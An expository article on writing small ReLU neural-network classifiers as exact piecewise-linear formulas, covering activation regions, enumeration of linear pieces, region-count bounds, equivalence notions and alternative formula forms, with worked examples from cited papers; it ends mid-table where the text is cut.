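# Rewriting a small ReLU classifier as an exact piecewise-linear formula and checking it against the network

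## What it means to write a ReLU classifier as a formula

A ReLU classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into classes and whose only nonlinear operation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Everything else in the network is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so the network computes a piecewise-linear function. This means its inputs divide into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the output is a linear expression plus a constant. Anyone who has the trained weights can therefore write the network as an exact, explicit formula in its inputs. The formula fits on a page when the network has a handful of units, but it is too long to be readable when there are thousands.

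### Units, layers and logits

A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through ReLU. A layer is a row of units that share the same inputs. Before ReLU, a layer computes an affine map Ax + b, which is a linear function plus a constant, where the matrix A holds the weights and the vector b holds the biases. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) defines a ReLU network as affine maps alternating with ReLU applied to every component, starting and ending with an affine map. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed like the coefficients in any other formula.

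A classifier outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit. With two classes, the sign of the logit difference, one logit minus the other, determines the prediction.

Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, print a network small enough to work through by hand, with randomly chosen weights. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

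- h₁ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1)
- y₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ + 2
- y₂ = −h₁ − 2h₂ + 2

If y₁ and y₂ are the logits of two classes, the constants cancel in their difference, leaving y₁ − y₂ = 3h₁ + h₂. ReLU outputs are never negative, so neither is this difference, and class 2 can never have the higher logit. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the range Eleftheriadis and colleagues use in their example, then x₁ + 2x₂ + 1 is at least 1, and so is the difference. This proves that the network predicts class 1 for every input in that range, which testing a thousand random inputs could only have suggested.

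### A network that is |x| − 1

An even smaller case has one input x, two hidden units and one output, which serves as the logit difference between a class "outer" and a class "inner":

d(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | d(x) | predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | outer |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | inner |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | inner |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | inner |
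| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | outer |

For positive x the second unit gives zero and d(x) = x − 1. For negative x the first unit gives zero and d(x) = −x − 1. At x = 0 both give zero and d(x) = −1. So d(x) = |x| − 1 for every real x.

So |x| − 1 exactly equals the network's logit difference at every input, and anything proved about the formula also holds for the network. The formula shows that the network predicts "outer" when x is more than 1 away from zero and "inner" when it is less than 1 away. At x = 1 and x = −1, the logit difference is zero, so a convention has to break the tie.

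The case-by-case argument above is the general method in miniature. A unit is on when its input z is positive and off otherwise. The list of which units are on and which are off at a given input is the activation pattern, and all the inputs that share one pattern make up an activation region. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. What remains is a chain of affine maps, which multiplies out to a single affine map. (Some authors, among them those of *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020), count a unit as on when z is exactly zero. The output is zero under either convention, so no value changes.)

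The network d has three activation regions: the positive numbers (on, off), the negative numbers (off, on) and the single point 0 (off, off). It has only two linear pieces, where a linear piece is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network is one affine map. The pieces meet at zero, where the slope of |x| jumps from −1 to +1. Changing one sign gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which has the same three activation regions but equals x, so it has a single linear piece. Its slope is 1 on both sides of zero because the kinks of the two units cancel.

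Writers use "linear region" for either thing. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature, along with several errors in published papers that came from mixing them up. Their "closed connected region" comes closest to a linear piece. It includes its boundary, so the two pieces of |x| − 1 are x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, which share the point 0.

### Dropping the softmax

Most classifiers end by turning their logits into probabilities, usually with the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. With two classes, the softmax reduces to the logistic function, or sigmoid, and the probability of "outer" is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Neither function is piecewise linear, but the formula can stop at the logits because a larger logit always gets a larger probability, so the logits already determine the predicted class. Applying the softmax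 to those logits recovers the probabilities.

Dividing 0.37|x| − 0.37 by 0.37 to simplify it loses the original probabilities, though it looks as harmless as the previous step. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that multiplying all logits by the same positive number preserves their order, and so every prediction, but changes the probabilities. At x = 3, the network d has a logit difference of 2, and the probability of "outer" is about 0.88. Multiplying the logits by ten brings that probability within about two billionths of 1. Writing down the factor lets you recover the original probabilities.

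The factor has to be the same for every class. If the logits are 1 and 2, tripling only the first changes the prediction. Mattei and Loureiro prove that multiplying by a common positive factor is the only linear rescaling that never changes the prediction. With more than two classes, even a common factor can change which of two inputs the classifier is more confident about. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example in which dividing all logits by three changes the confidences of two inputs from 0.576 and 0.512 to 0.411 and 0.428. This reversal cannot happen with two classes, because confidence then depends only on the size of the logit difference and rises with it.

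### Two routes to a formula

The formula that takes the network's place is the surrogate, and there are two quite different ways to get one.

The first is algebra on the weights, as with |x| − 1. Each step replaces an expression with an equal one, so the result equals the network. Two recent papers develop this method. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) gives an algorithm that translates ReLU networks with inputs between 0 and 1 into a list of regions, each with its linear piece. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) describes how to extract a formula in a many-valued logic with truth values from 0 to 1.

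The second way is to run the network on many inputs, record the outputs and look for an expression that fits them, without using the weights. Symbolic regression, for instance, does this by searching over candidate expressions. The result is often much shorter than a formula derived algebraically from the weights, but it can only be considered an approximation until someone shows that it matches the network exactly.

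Fitting a formula to a network's outputs can recover the network's function exactly, but it cannot show that the match is exact, because finitely many matching points are compatible with any behaviour in between. For example, a search run on the outputs of d might well return |x| − 1, which equals d everywhere. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) therefore overstates the case against fitting a little when it says there is always a gap between a mimic model and the network it imitates.

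Their experiment shows how large the gap can get. On images of clothing, they compared their exact rewriting with LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple model around one input at a time. The exact version reproduced the network's predicted probabilities on every image. LIME's estimates differed somewhat from the network's in telling ankle boots from bags and greatly in telling coats from pullovers. Some of LIME's estimates also fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

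### Exact where, in what arithmetic, and for what

A claim that a formula is "exact" is incomplete until three things are specified. Suppose a fit to the network d, which computes |x| − 1, returns x² − 1. The two are equal at −1, 0 and 1 but differ at every other input. At x = 0.5 the formula gives −0.75 and the network gives −0.5, and at x = 3 they give 8 and 2. Yet x² − 1 is positive exactly when |x| − 1 is, so the formula predicts the same class as the network for every x. Whether x² − 1 is an exact surrogate therefore depends on which inputs are compared and whether the values or only the classes must match.

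**The domain.** The formula x − 1 is exact for d when inputs cannot be negative, as with pixel brightness, but it is badly wrong over all real numbers. In the two-input network above, the second ReLU does nothing as long as the inputs stay between 0 and 1, so one may delete it only for inputs in that range. Published methods have similar restrictions. The Łukasiewicz extraction assumes inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. It also assumes integer weights at first, though later parts of the work extend it to rational and real weights. Chu and colleagues' algorithm collects only the regions that contain training examples, so an input outside them needs a new entry.

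The formula is derived in real arithmetic, but networks run on hardware with finite precision, usually in a 32-bit format that rounds after each operation. For example, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) equals 1 in real arithmetic for every x ≥ 0. In 32-bit arithmetic at x = 100,000,000, x + 1 rounds back to x and the result is 0. If the expression is the difference between two class scores, a clear prediction becomes a tie. Rounding can also change results at less extreme inputs, because it makes the order of additions matter, and a rewritten formula will usually add terms in a different order from the network. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the differences between real and finite-precision arithmetic are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that existing verification tools produce.

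Eleftheriadis and colleagues distinguish three relations between two networks on a stated domain, which also apply directly to a network and its surrogate. Strict equivalence means equal outputs at every input. Approximate equivalence means outputs that differ by less than some tolerance ε. Argmax equivalence means the same top class, whatever the scores. The surrogate x² − 1 is argmax equivalent to the network, but on the whole real line it is neither strictly nor approximately equivalent.

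A formula can have a small logit error without matching the network's labels, and vice versa. For example, |x| − 1.01 never differs from the network's output by more than 0.01, but it gives the wrong class for every input between 1 and 1.01. Work on proving these properties therefore treats them as separate problems. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) uses a different argument for label equivalence than for ε-equivalence, because a counterexample to label equivalence must give another class strictly the highest logit.

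The distinction matters in practice when the simplification takes several steps. If each formula is strictly equivalent to the one before it, the last is strictly equivalent to the network. The same holds for argmax equivalence but, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues point out, not for closeness within ε. Two steps that each stay within 0.1 guarantee only that the first and last functions are within 0.2 of each other, so the error bounds have to be added up across steps.

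"Exact" without qualification means the strongest of these: in real-number arithmetic, the formula and the network have the same logits, or the same logit difference, at every input in the stated domain.

### Why anyone does this

The simplest reason to write a classifier as a formula is to read its decision rule. A person can check a rule like "outer if x is more than 1 from zero" against the classifier's purpose. A formula also makes proofs possible. For example, it follows directly from this rule that an input of 0.5 keeps its class under any change smaller than 0.5, which sampling could not prove.

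A formula can also help explain a classifier's errors. Chu and colleagues, who developed the OpenBox method, proved in 2018 that a piecewise-linear network equals a set of linear classifiers, each valid on its own convex region of inputs. They used the coefficients of those classifiers to work out why particular images were misclassified. One coat with a scattered mosaic pattern, for example, matched more of the features that counted towards "pullover" than towards "coat". But an exact formula can still be unreadable. For coats and pullovers, the ordinary network's coefficients were cluttered and hard to interpret, and they became legible only when the team trained the network under extra constraints.

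A more recent motive comes from AI alignment research. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC argued that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. The largest model ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and it had tried and failed to understand one with 432. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk given at the end of August, Hilton (2026) still described models of this size as remarkably hard to interpret in full.

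Beyond a formula, ARC asks for an estimate of how well the model performs, deduced from the weights rather than from test runs. It accepts a piece-by-piece analysis as full understanding only for its very smallest models, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth.

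## Finding every linear piece of a trained network

One run of the network and a few matrix multiplications are enough to find the affine map it applies at a given input. Finding the maps for all inputs requires a search, and the length of that search is the main reason exact formulas are still limited to small networks.

### The affine map at one input

Run the network on the input and note which units are on. For each hidden layer, write the result as a mask: a square matrix whose diagonal has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off, with zeros everywhere else. Multiplying the layer's weighted inputs by this mask does exactly what ReLU does, for as long as the activation pattern stays the same. In a network with two hidden layers, the two masks S₁ and S₂ therefore replace the two ReLU steps, and the network becomes f(x) = Ax + D, where

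- A = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁
- D = b₃ + W₃S₂b₂ + W₃S₂W₂S₁b₁

The W's are the weight matrices and the b's are the biases, numbered from the input side. Each bias passes only through the layers after it, so D is a sum of three terms. Each additional layer adds one mask and one weight matrix to the product.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) gives the formulas in this form. Its method, Re3 (ReLU Region Reasoning), computes A and D separately for each input in a dataset. OpenBox, a 2018 method by Chu and colleagues, had already used an equivalent product that also covers other piecewise-linear units, with each unit's current slope and intercept in place of the 1s and 0s.

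A network small enough to follow by hand comes from Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*. It has two inputs, a and b, and seven hidden units in two layers:

- h₁ = ReLU(a + 2b), h₂ = ReLU(a − 2b), h₃ = ReLU(−a − 2b), h₄ = ReLU(−a + 2b)
- u₁ = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ − 2, u₂ = h₁ − 6, u₃ = h₄ − 6
- f = −ReLU(u₁) + 3ReLU(u₂) + 3ReLU(u₃)

At a = 3 and b = 2, the first layer's weighted inputs are 7, −1, −7 and 1, so the diagonal of S₁ is (1, 0, 0, 1). The second layer then has u₁ = 6, u₂ = 1 and u₃ = −5, so the diagonal of S₂ is (1, 1, 0). The output is −6 + 3 = −3.

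The same calculation can be done with matrices. The product W₂S₁W₁ has the rows (0, 4), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and S₂ sets the last row to zero. The output weights −1 and 3 combine the other two into A = −(0, 4) + 3(1, 2) = (3, 2). Only the second layer has non-zero biases, so D = (−1)(−2) + 3(−6) = −16. The affine map at this input is therefore 3a + 2b − 16, which equals −3 at a = 3, b = 2, as expected.

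Barua and colleagues report that Re3 reproduced the network's predictions without error on their datasets. The algebra guarantees this apart from rounding, so the experiment mainly tests whether the code is correct.

### The inequalities that bound the region

The map 3a + 2b − 16 is valid only while all seven units keep their state. Each unit contributes one inequality, whose coefficients are already in the partial products. A first-layer unit's weighted input is a row of W₁x + b₁. A second-layer unit's weighted input is a row of W₂S₁W₁x + W₂S₁b₁ + b₂, which is also affine in the original inputs once S₁ is fixed. The weighted input must be positive if the unit is on, and zero or negative if it is off. These inequalities define a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents that may extend to infinity.

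For the input above, the seven conditions are:

- first layer: a + 2b > 0, a − 2b ≤ 0, −a − 2b ≤ 0, −a + 2b > 0
- second layer: 4b − 2 > 0, a + 2b − 6 > 0, −a + 2b − 6 ≤ 0

Most of these inequalities are redundant. If a + 2b > 6, then a + 2b > 0. Together with a < 2b, it also implies b > 1.5, so 4b − 2 > 0. The remaining inequalities are a < 2b, a + 2b > 6 and 2b − a ≤ 6. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) find redundant inequalities mechanically by reversing one at a time and keeping the others. If no point satisfies the altered list, the original inequality was redundant.

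The distance from an input to the nearest of these boundaries is how far the input can move before the affine map may change. Barua and colleagues compute it by dividing the size of each unit's weighted input by the length of that unit's own weight row, then taking the smallest result over all layers. They describe this number as the smallest adjustment that moves the input into a different region.

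That is right only for the first layer, whose weights act directly on the inputs. A second-layer unit's weights act on the first layer's outputs, so the quotient measures a distance in that space, and the first layer may have stretched or shrunk distances. The correct divisor is the length of the unit's row in W₂S₁W₁, or in the corresponding longer product for deeper layers. Xu and colleagues compute these rows layer by layer.

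In the example network, the same seven inequalities hold at a = 2, b = 2.25, and u₂ = 0.5. The unit's own weight row is (1, 0, 0, 0), which has length 1, so the published formula gives a distance of 0.5, the smallest value over all seven units. In terms of the inputs, however, u₂ = a + 2b − 6. The row (1, 2) has length √5, so the true distance is 0.5/√5, or about 0.22. Lowering b by 0.3 stays within the published distance but turns u₂ off and changes the affine map. If the first layer had small weights, the published distance would be too small instead.

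This affects some of the Re3 results. On Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, Barua and colleagues report a median distance of 0.145 for the network with two hidden layers and 0.109 for the one with three, and conclude that depth makes regions smaller. If the code follows the printed formula, these medians mix distances between inputs with distances between hidden-layer outputs, so they cannot establish that conclusion, though it may well be true.

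### The XOR network

XOR, or "exclusive or", is the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A network with two hidden units computes it:

f = ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1), where s = x₁ + x₂

At the four corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) it returns 0, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting ½ turns it into a logit difference for the classes "exactly one" and "not exactly one". Two units have four conceivable activation patterns:

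| ReLU(s) | ReLU(s − 1) | conditions | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | s ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 < s ≤ 1 | s |
| on | on | s > 1 | 2 − s |
| off | on | s ≤ 0 and s > 1 | no such input |

The last pattern is infeasible because no number is both at most 0 and greater than 1. The other three regions have three different affine maps, so the network has exactly three linear pieces: 0, s and 2 − s. They are parallel bands across the plane, because the network depends on its two inputs only through their sum. (The same function can be written in other ways, with absolute values or with minima and maxima.)

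The last row is easy to rule out by eye, but with dozens of units and inputs this takes a linear program, a standard computation that maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities or reports that no point satisfies them all. The program can also check that the region has some room inside it. It includes a variable t, requires the weighted input of every "on" unit to be at least t and that of every "off" unit to be at most −t, and maximises t up to some cap such as 1. (For a unit whose weighted input is constant on the region, checking the sign is enough.) For the XOR network's middle band the maximum is ½, reached at s = ½. For the infeasible pattern it is −½, and a negative maximum means that no input produces the pattern.

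Requiring room also removes regions with no interior, such as the single point x = 0 in the network for |x| − 1. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) likewise uses "cell" only for regions with the full dimension of the input space. Omitting the lower-dimensional regions loses nothing, because a ReLU network is continuous and the formulas of the neighbouring regions already give the right values there.

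### Searching for all the regions

Trying every pattern works for two units, but the number of patterns doubles with each unit added. The seven-unit example has 128 patterns, and a network with 40 hidden units has about a trillion. Practical methods avoid checking most of them.

One method splits the input space layer by layer. It starts with the whole domain as a single region and goes through the units of the first layer in turn, cutting in two each region that a unit's boundary passes through and leaving the others whole. It then repeats the process for the next layer inside each region separately, using the rows of W₂S₁W₁ that belong to that region. The method discards an infeasible branch as soon as it finds one, along with every pattern that would extend it.

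In the seven-unit network, the first layer has only two distinct boundaries, a + 2b = 0 and a − 2b = 0, because h₃ and h₄ switch on the same lines as h₁ and h₂. These lines cut the plane into four regions, and the second-layer expressions are different in each:

| a + 2b | a − 2b | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | regions after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2a − 2 | a + 2b − 6 | −6 | 3 |
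| positive | negative | 4b − 2 | a + 2b − 6 | −a + 2b − 6 | 5 |
| negative | negative | −2a − 2 | −6 | −a + 2b − 6 | 3 |
| negative | positive | −4b − 2 | −6 | −6 | 2 |

In the second row of the table, three units could have eight patterns, but only five are feasible. If u₁ is off there, b is at most ½, so a + 2b and −a + 2b are far below 6 and the other two units are off as well. In total, 13 of the 128 patterns correspond to regions.

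Some of these activation regions share an affine map. Each of the four first-layer regions contains an activation region where all three second-layer units are off and f is 0. These four activation regions meet at the origin and together form the rectangle with a between −1 and 1 and b between −½ and ½. The other nine activation regions each have a different map, so the network has ten linear pieces. After the search, one more step finds these pieces by comparing the maps of neighbouring regions and joining regions with equal maps. A joined piece need not be convex. For example, max(0, min(x₁, x₂)) is zero on an L-shaped piece that covers three quarters of the plane.

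Schlüter and Nolte reach the same 13 regions by symbolic execution, a software testing technique that runs a program on variables instead of numbers and follows every branch. They first rewrite the network as a program in which each ReLU is an if-statement that sets the value to zero if it is at most zero. The conditions along one path through the program are the region's inequalities, and the expression at the end of the path is its affine map. The paths can be arranged as a decision tree that gives the same output as the network for every input. Each fork tests one condition on the input, and the leaf at the end of the path contains the formula for that input. When only a few paths matter, the tree can be left partly unexplored, with the rest of the network's program still to run at some leaves.

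Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, had earlier listed the regions and affine maps for flat, two-dimensional slices of the input space. Their algorithm stores each region as the corners of a polygon and cuts the polygon wherever a unit changes sign between corners. The worst case is still exponential, but the input space can have many more than two dimensions. They used the method to draw the exact decision boundaries of an aircraft collision-avoidance network in seconds.

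Their introductory example also shows how much restricting the domain can reduce the number of regions. The network has three inputs and four hidden units, so there are 16 possible on/off patterns. On the square where x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 3 and x₃ is 0, the fourth unit's weighted input is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 5. This never exceeds −2, so the unit is always off, which rules out eight patterns. Two more would require x₂ to be negative, so six regions remain.

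#### Stepping from neighbour to neighbour

One can also start from any input and search region by region instead of cutting up the whole domain. Xu and colleagues take the activation pattern of the starting region, flip one unit at a time, and use a linear program to check whether each new pattern is feasible. They add every feasible pattern to a queue, and the search ends when the queue is empty. From the region s ≤ 0 of the XOR network, flipping ReLU(s) gives the middle band, while flipping ReLU(s − 1) gives an infeasible pattern. Flipping ReLU(s − 1) from the middle band then gives the last region.

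Xu and colleagues prove that this search misses no region, but the proof depends on a feasibility test that accepts regions consisting of only a point or a line, which is easy to get wrong in code. In the network for |x| − 1, both units switch at x = 0, so going from the positive to the negative numbers flips two units at once. A search that flips one unit at a time has to pass through a pattern that holds only at x = 0. If the linear program requires every region to have an interior, the search stops there and never finds the other half of the function. The search therefore has to keep these thin regions until it finishes.

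In a deep network, crossing a first-layer boundary changes the expressions for every unit in later layers, as the table for the seven-unit network shows. Flipping one entry of the pattern and keeping the old inequalities would therefore test the wrong region. Xu and colleagues instead walk through the first-layer regions, run a separate walk through the second layer inside each one, and continue this way through the remaining layers. Within a bounded domain, they first discard every unit whose boundary does not cross the current region, so the worst-case number of patterns doubles with each boundary that crosses the region instead of with each unit in the network.

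A general-purpose solver can also do the search. In *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, Dethise and Canini give each ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1. They then use a mixed-integer solver, which handles both these variables and continuous ones, to find an input and pattern that satisfy the network's equations. They record the pattern, add a constraint that forbids it, and solve again until no patterns remain. They say the method does not scale to large models such as image classifiers.

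The solver works to a precision of 10⁻⁸, which Dethise and Canini consider essentially negligible. It probably is negligible for explaining a model, but a formula meant to be exact at every input can't miss even a very thin region. Ruling that out requires solving the linear programs in exact fractions, which is slower but possible because every stored weight is a fraction.

### How many regions to expect

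For one hidden layer there is a simple upper limit. With two inputs, each unit's boundary is a line. A new line crosses each of the k lines already there at most once, so they cut it into at most k + 1 segments, and each segment splits one region in two. The m lines of m units therefore make at most 1 + 1 + 2 + … + m regions. For any number of inputs d, the limit is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

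where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. This is a case of Zaslavsky's theorem, which, as *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions* (2023) explains, counts the regions that a set of flat boundaries creates. Boundaries placed at random reach the limit. The XOR network, with m = 2 and d = 2, could have four regions but has three because its two lines are parallel.

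The sum is 2ᵐ, and every pattern can occur, when there are at least as many inputs as units. With far fewer inputs than units, the sum is much smaller. Xu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and one layer of 20 units, which has over a million conceivable patterns but at most 211 regions. They counted 91 regions within the square they examined.

Depth can multiply the number of pieces because a later layer can reuse the pieces of an earlier one. As s goes from 0 to 2, the XOR function f rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If we double its output and feed it into a second copy of the function, the second copy receives the full range from 0 to 2 twice, once going up and once going down, and rises and falls each time. That makes four pieces, and a third copy makes eight. Ten copies use 20 units and produce 1,024 pieces between s = 0 and s = 2, while 20 units in a single layer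 on one input could produce at most 21.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proved the general version. For a fixed number of inputs, the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width. However, *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) pointed out that with many inputs, a single wide layer can have more regions than a deep network with the same number of units. With enough inputs, a single layer can realise every on/off pattern of its units. A deep network can't, because when its whole first layer is off, everything after it is constant, which rules out most patterns that begin that way.

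These are maxima, and a trained network may have far fewer pieces. The tower of XOR blocks gains pieces only because values are doubled between blocks. Without the doubling, the second copy receives only values from 0 to 1 and returns them unchanged, so ten copies have the same two pieces as one. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) argues that networks close to the exponential maximum are generally this fragile, losing most of their regions after a small random change to the weights. Under its assumptions, each unit in a network with randomly drawn weights adds on average only a constant number of regions along a line through the input space. In Xu and colleagues' second example, a layer of ten units divided the square into 20 regions, and adding a layer of five units raised the number only to 41.

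This is encouraging for small networks, but it does not tell us how many regions a network has in advance. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the regions is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

### Pieces collected from data

A full search takes a lot of computation, so many methods, including OpenBox and Re3, compute only the regions that contain data. OpenBox computes an affine map only when an example's pattern is new, while Re3 computes one for every example. Either way, the amount of computation grows with the number of examples instead of the number of possible patterns.

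Barua and colleagues applied Re3 to five public tabular datasets: iris flowers, wheat seeds, phone motion sensors (standing or walking), a US health survey (diabetes or not) and Spambase (emails marked as spam or not). On each dataset they trained three networks, with one hidden layer (8 units), two (8 and 4) and three (16, 8 and 4), using 80% of the records for training and the rest for testing. They report counts of "linear regions", but these are activation regions because they identify each one by its activation pattern.

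| dataset | inputs | records | training regions: 8 units | 8 and 4 | 16, 8 and 4 | test regions: 16, 8 and 4 | of these, unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 150 | 12 | 17 | 35 | 11 | 2 |
| Seeds | 7 | 210 | 26 | 33 | 52 | 25 | 8 |
| Phone sensors | 6 | 31,991 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 | 722 | 86 |
| Health survey | 16 | 253,680 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 | 1,035 | 77 |
| Spambase | 57 | 4,601 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 | 507 | 235 |

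The table doesn't show how much of the rise from left to right comes from depth and how much from the number of hidden units, which also grows from 8 in the smallest network to 28 in the largest.

The smallest network, which has eight units and takes the four Iris measurements as input, can have at most 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 163 linear regions. The data fell into 12 regions, so the network has at least that many, but this count doesn't show whether it has more. All 30 or so test flowers fell into regions that already contained training flowers. This makes the list of 12 look complete for Iris, but doesn't prove that it is.

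On Spambase, the test emails fell into 507 regions of the three-layer network, and 235 of these, or 46%, contained no training email. Each of those 235 regions holds at least one of the roughly 920 test emails, so at least a quarter of the test emails had no affine map on the list collected in training. Re3 can compute the missing map when such an email arrives because it still has the network, but a formula meant to replace the network can't. For networks that read the raw pixels of handwritten digits, Barua and colleagues found nearly one region per image, so the list is no longer a summary.

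The OpenBox experiments give similar proportions. Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden units on 20,000 points in the plane and found 266 patterns in use, out of about 4.2 million possible. They attribute the small share to dependence between layers, where the states of the early units largely determine those of the later ones. When they trained the same architecture with weights constrained to be non-negative and sparse, the count fell to 41. On boots and bags, it fell from 78 to 3. Ordinary weight penalties seem less reliable, since Barua and colleagues found that they sometimes increased the number of regions.

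In the XOR network, a missing piece can make the formula wrong at inputs outside the data. Suppose the data contain only (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). They yield the pieces 0 and s, and a formula made of these two matches the network at all three points. At the missing corner (1, 1), extending s gives 2 where the network gives 0, so the formula predicts the wrong class.

A list of regions collected from data is still a good starting point for the neighbour search. The search tests what lies across each listed region's boundaries inside the domain, adds any region not yet on the list, and repeats the test for the new regions. If the domain is convex, the list is complete once it contains every neighbour of every listed region. For the XOR data, this adds one region. For the Spambase network, the 16 units of the first layer alone can have up to 65,536 patterns on 57 inputs, so the 1,981 regions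 found in training may be a small part of the total.

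## Writing the pieces as one formula and shortening it without changing it

A complete list of regions and affine maps is already an exact formula, but it is seldom the shortest. For Schlüter and Nolte's seven-unit network the list has 13 entries, and the same function fits on one line:

f = 3ReLU(a + 2b − 6) + 3ReLU(−a + 2b − 6) − max(0, 2|a| − 2, 4|b| − 2)

Getting there takes a choice of form and a few identities, all of them exact.

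### Five forms for one function

The XOR function depends only on s = x₁ + x₂, so it is short in every form:

| form | the XOR function | which ReLU networks have one |
|---|---|---|
| list of cases | 0 if s ≤ 0; s if 0 < s ≤ 1; 2 − s if s > 1 | all |
| sum of ReLU terms | ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) | those that one hidden layer could replace |
| nested ReLUs | ReLU(s) − ReLU(ReLU(s) + s − 2) | all |
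| minimum of maxima | min(max(0, s), 2 − s) | all |
| difference of two convex maxima | max(0, s) − max(0, 2s − 2) | all |

A network with one hidden layer is already a sum of ReLU terms, and a deeper network is already a nested expression. The nested entry in the table comes from rewriting the minimum of maxima with the identity min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q).

The sum of ReLU terms is the only form that is not always available. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024) note in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* that a deep network with two or more inputs may have no equivalent with a single hidden layer. For example, max(0, min(x₁, x₂)) has no such equivalent, because it bends along the line x₁ = 0 only where x₂ is positive. A ReLU term bends by the same amount along an entire line, so a sum of ReLU terms cannot bend along only part of one. If the inputs are never negative,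 the problem disappears, because the function is then x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Building a minimum of maxima starts with finding where any two of the affine maps are equal. For XOR, the maps 0, s and 2 − s cross at s = 0, 1 and 2, so their order is fixed within each of four intervals. Each interval contributes the maximum of all the maps that lie at or below the function there. These maxima are max(0, s) for the two intervals up to s = 1, max(0, 2 − s) between 1 and 2, and 2 − s above 2. Each maximum equals the function in its own interval and, because the function is continuous, never falls below it elsewhere. The minimum of all the maxima is therefore the function. Since max(0, 2 − s) is never smaller than 2 − s, it can be removed. The method works for any number of inputs on a convex domain.

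The last form needs no list of regions. It uses convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards; a maximum of affine maps is one example. We go through the network layer by layer, writing each unit's weighted input as P − Q, where P and Q are convex. ReLU then gives max(P, Q) − Q, which is still a difference of convex functions. A negative weight in the next layer swaps the two parts. In the XOR network, the weight −2 moves ReLU(s − 1) into the subtracted part, where it becomes max(0, 2s − 2).

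### Length and readability

Conversion can make a formula much longer. The tower of XOR blocks from the previous section, with values doubled between blocks, is a good test. With two blocks and s between 0 and 2, it equals

ReLU(2s) − 2ReLU(2s − 1) + 2ReLU(2s − 2) − 2ReLU(2s − 3)

The formula replaces four nested units with four terms, so it is no larger than the network. But with one input, each ReLU term adds at most one bend, so a ten-block tower with 1,024 pieces needs at least 1,023 terms to replace its 20 units.

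Nested expressions grow because they repeat units. If a network has three hidden layers of ten units and every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, substituting everything into one expression produces 1,000 copies of first-layer units. Defining each unit once, with a name and its own line, avoids this. A difference of convex maxima grows when sums are merged, since combining n maxima with two entries each into a single maximum can produce 2ⁿ entries. It is usually better to leave them as a sum, which is still convex.

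The minimum of maxima is probably the easiest form to read for someone who wants to know the predicted class. A minimum is positive when all its entries are positive, and a maximum is positive when at least one is, so checking whether a logit difference is positive reduces to checking linear conditions joined by "and" and "or". Subtracting ½ from the XOR formula gives min(max(−½, s − ½), 3/2 − s). The constant −½ is never positive, so the rule is "s is above ½ and below 3/2".

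The sum of ReLU terms shows more clearly how the output responds to a change in the input. The slope starts at 0, rises by 1 at s = 0 and falls by 2 at s = 1. A list of cases is convenient for calculating one output by hand. None of the forms helps much when every affine map has dozens of coefficients.

### Simplifications that leave the function unchanged

| simplification | what to check | where it is valid |
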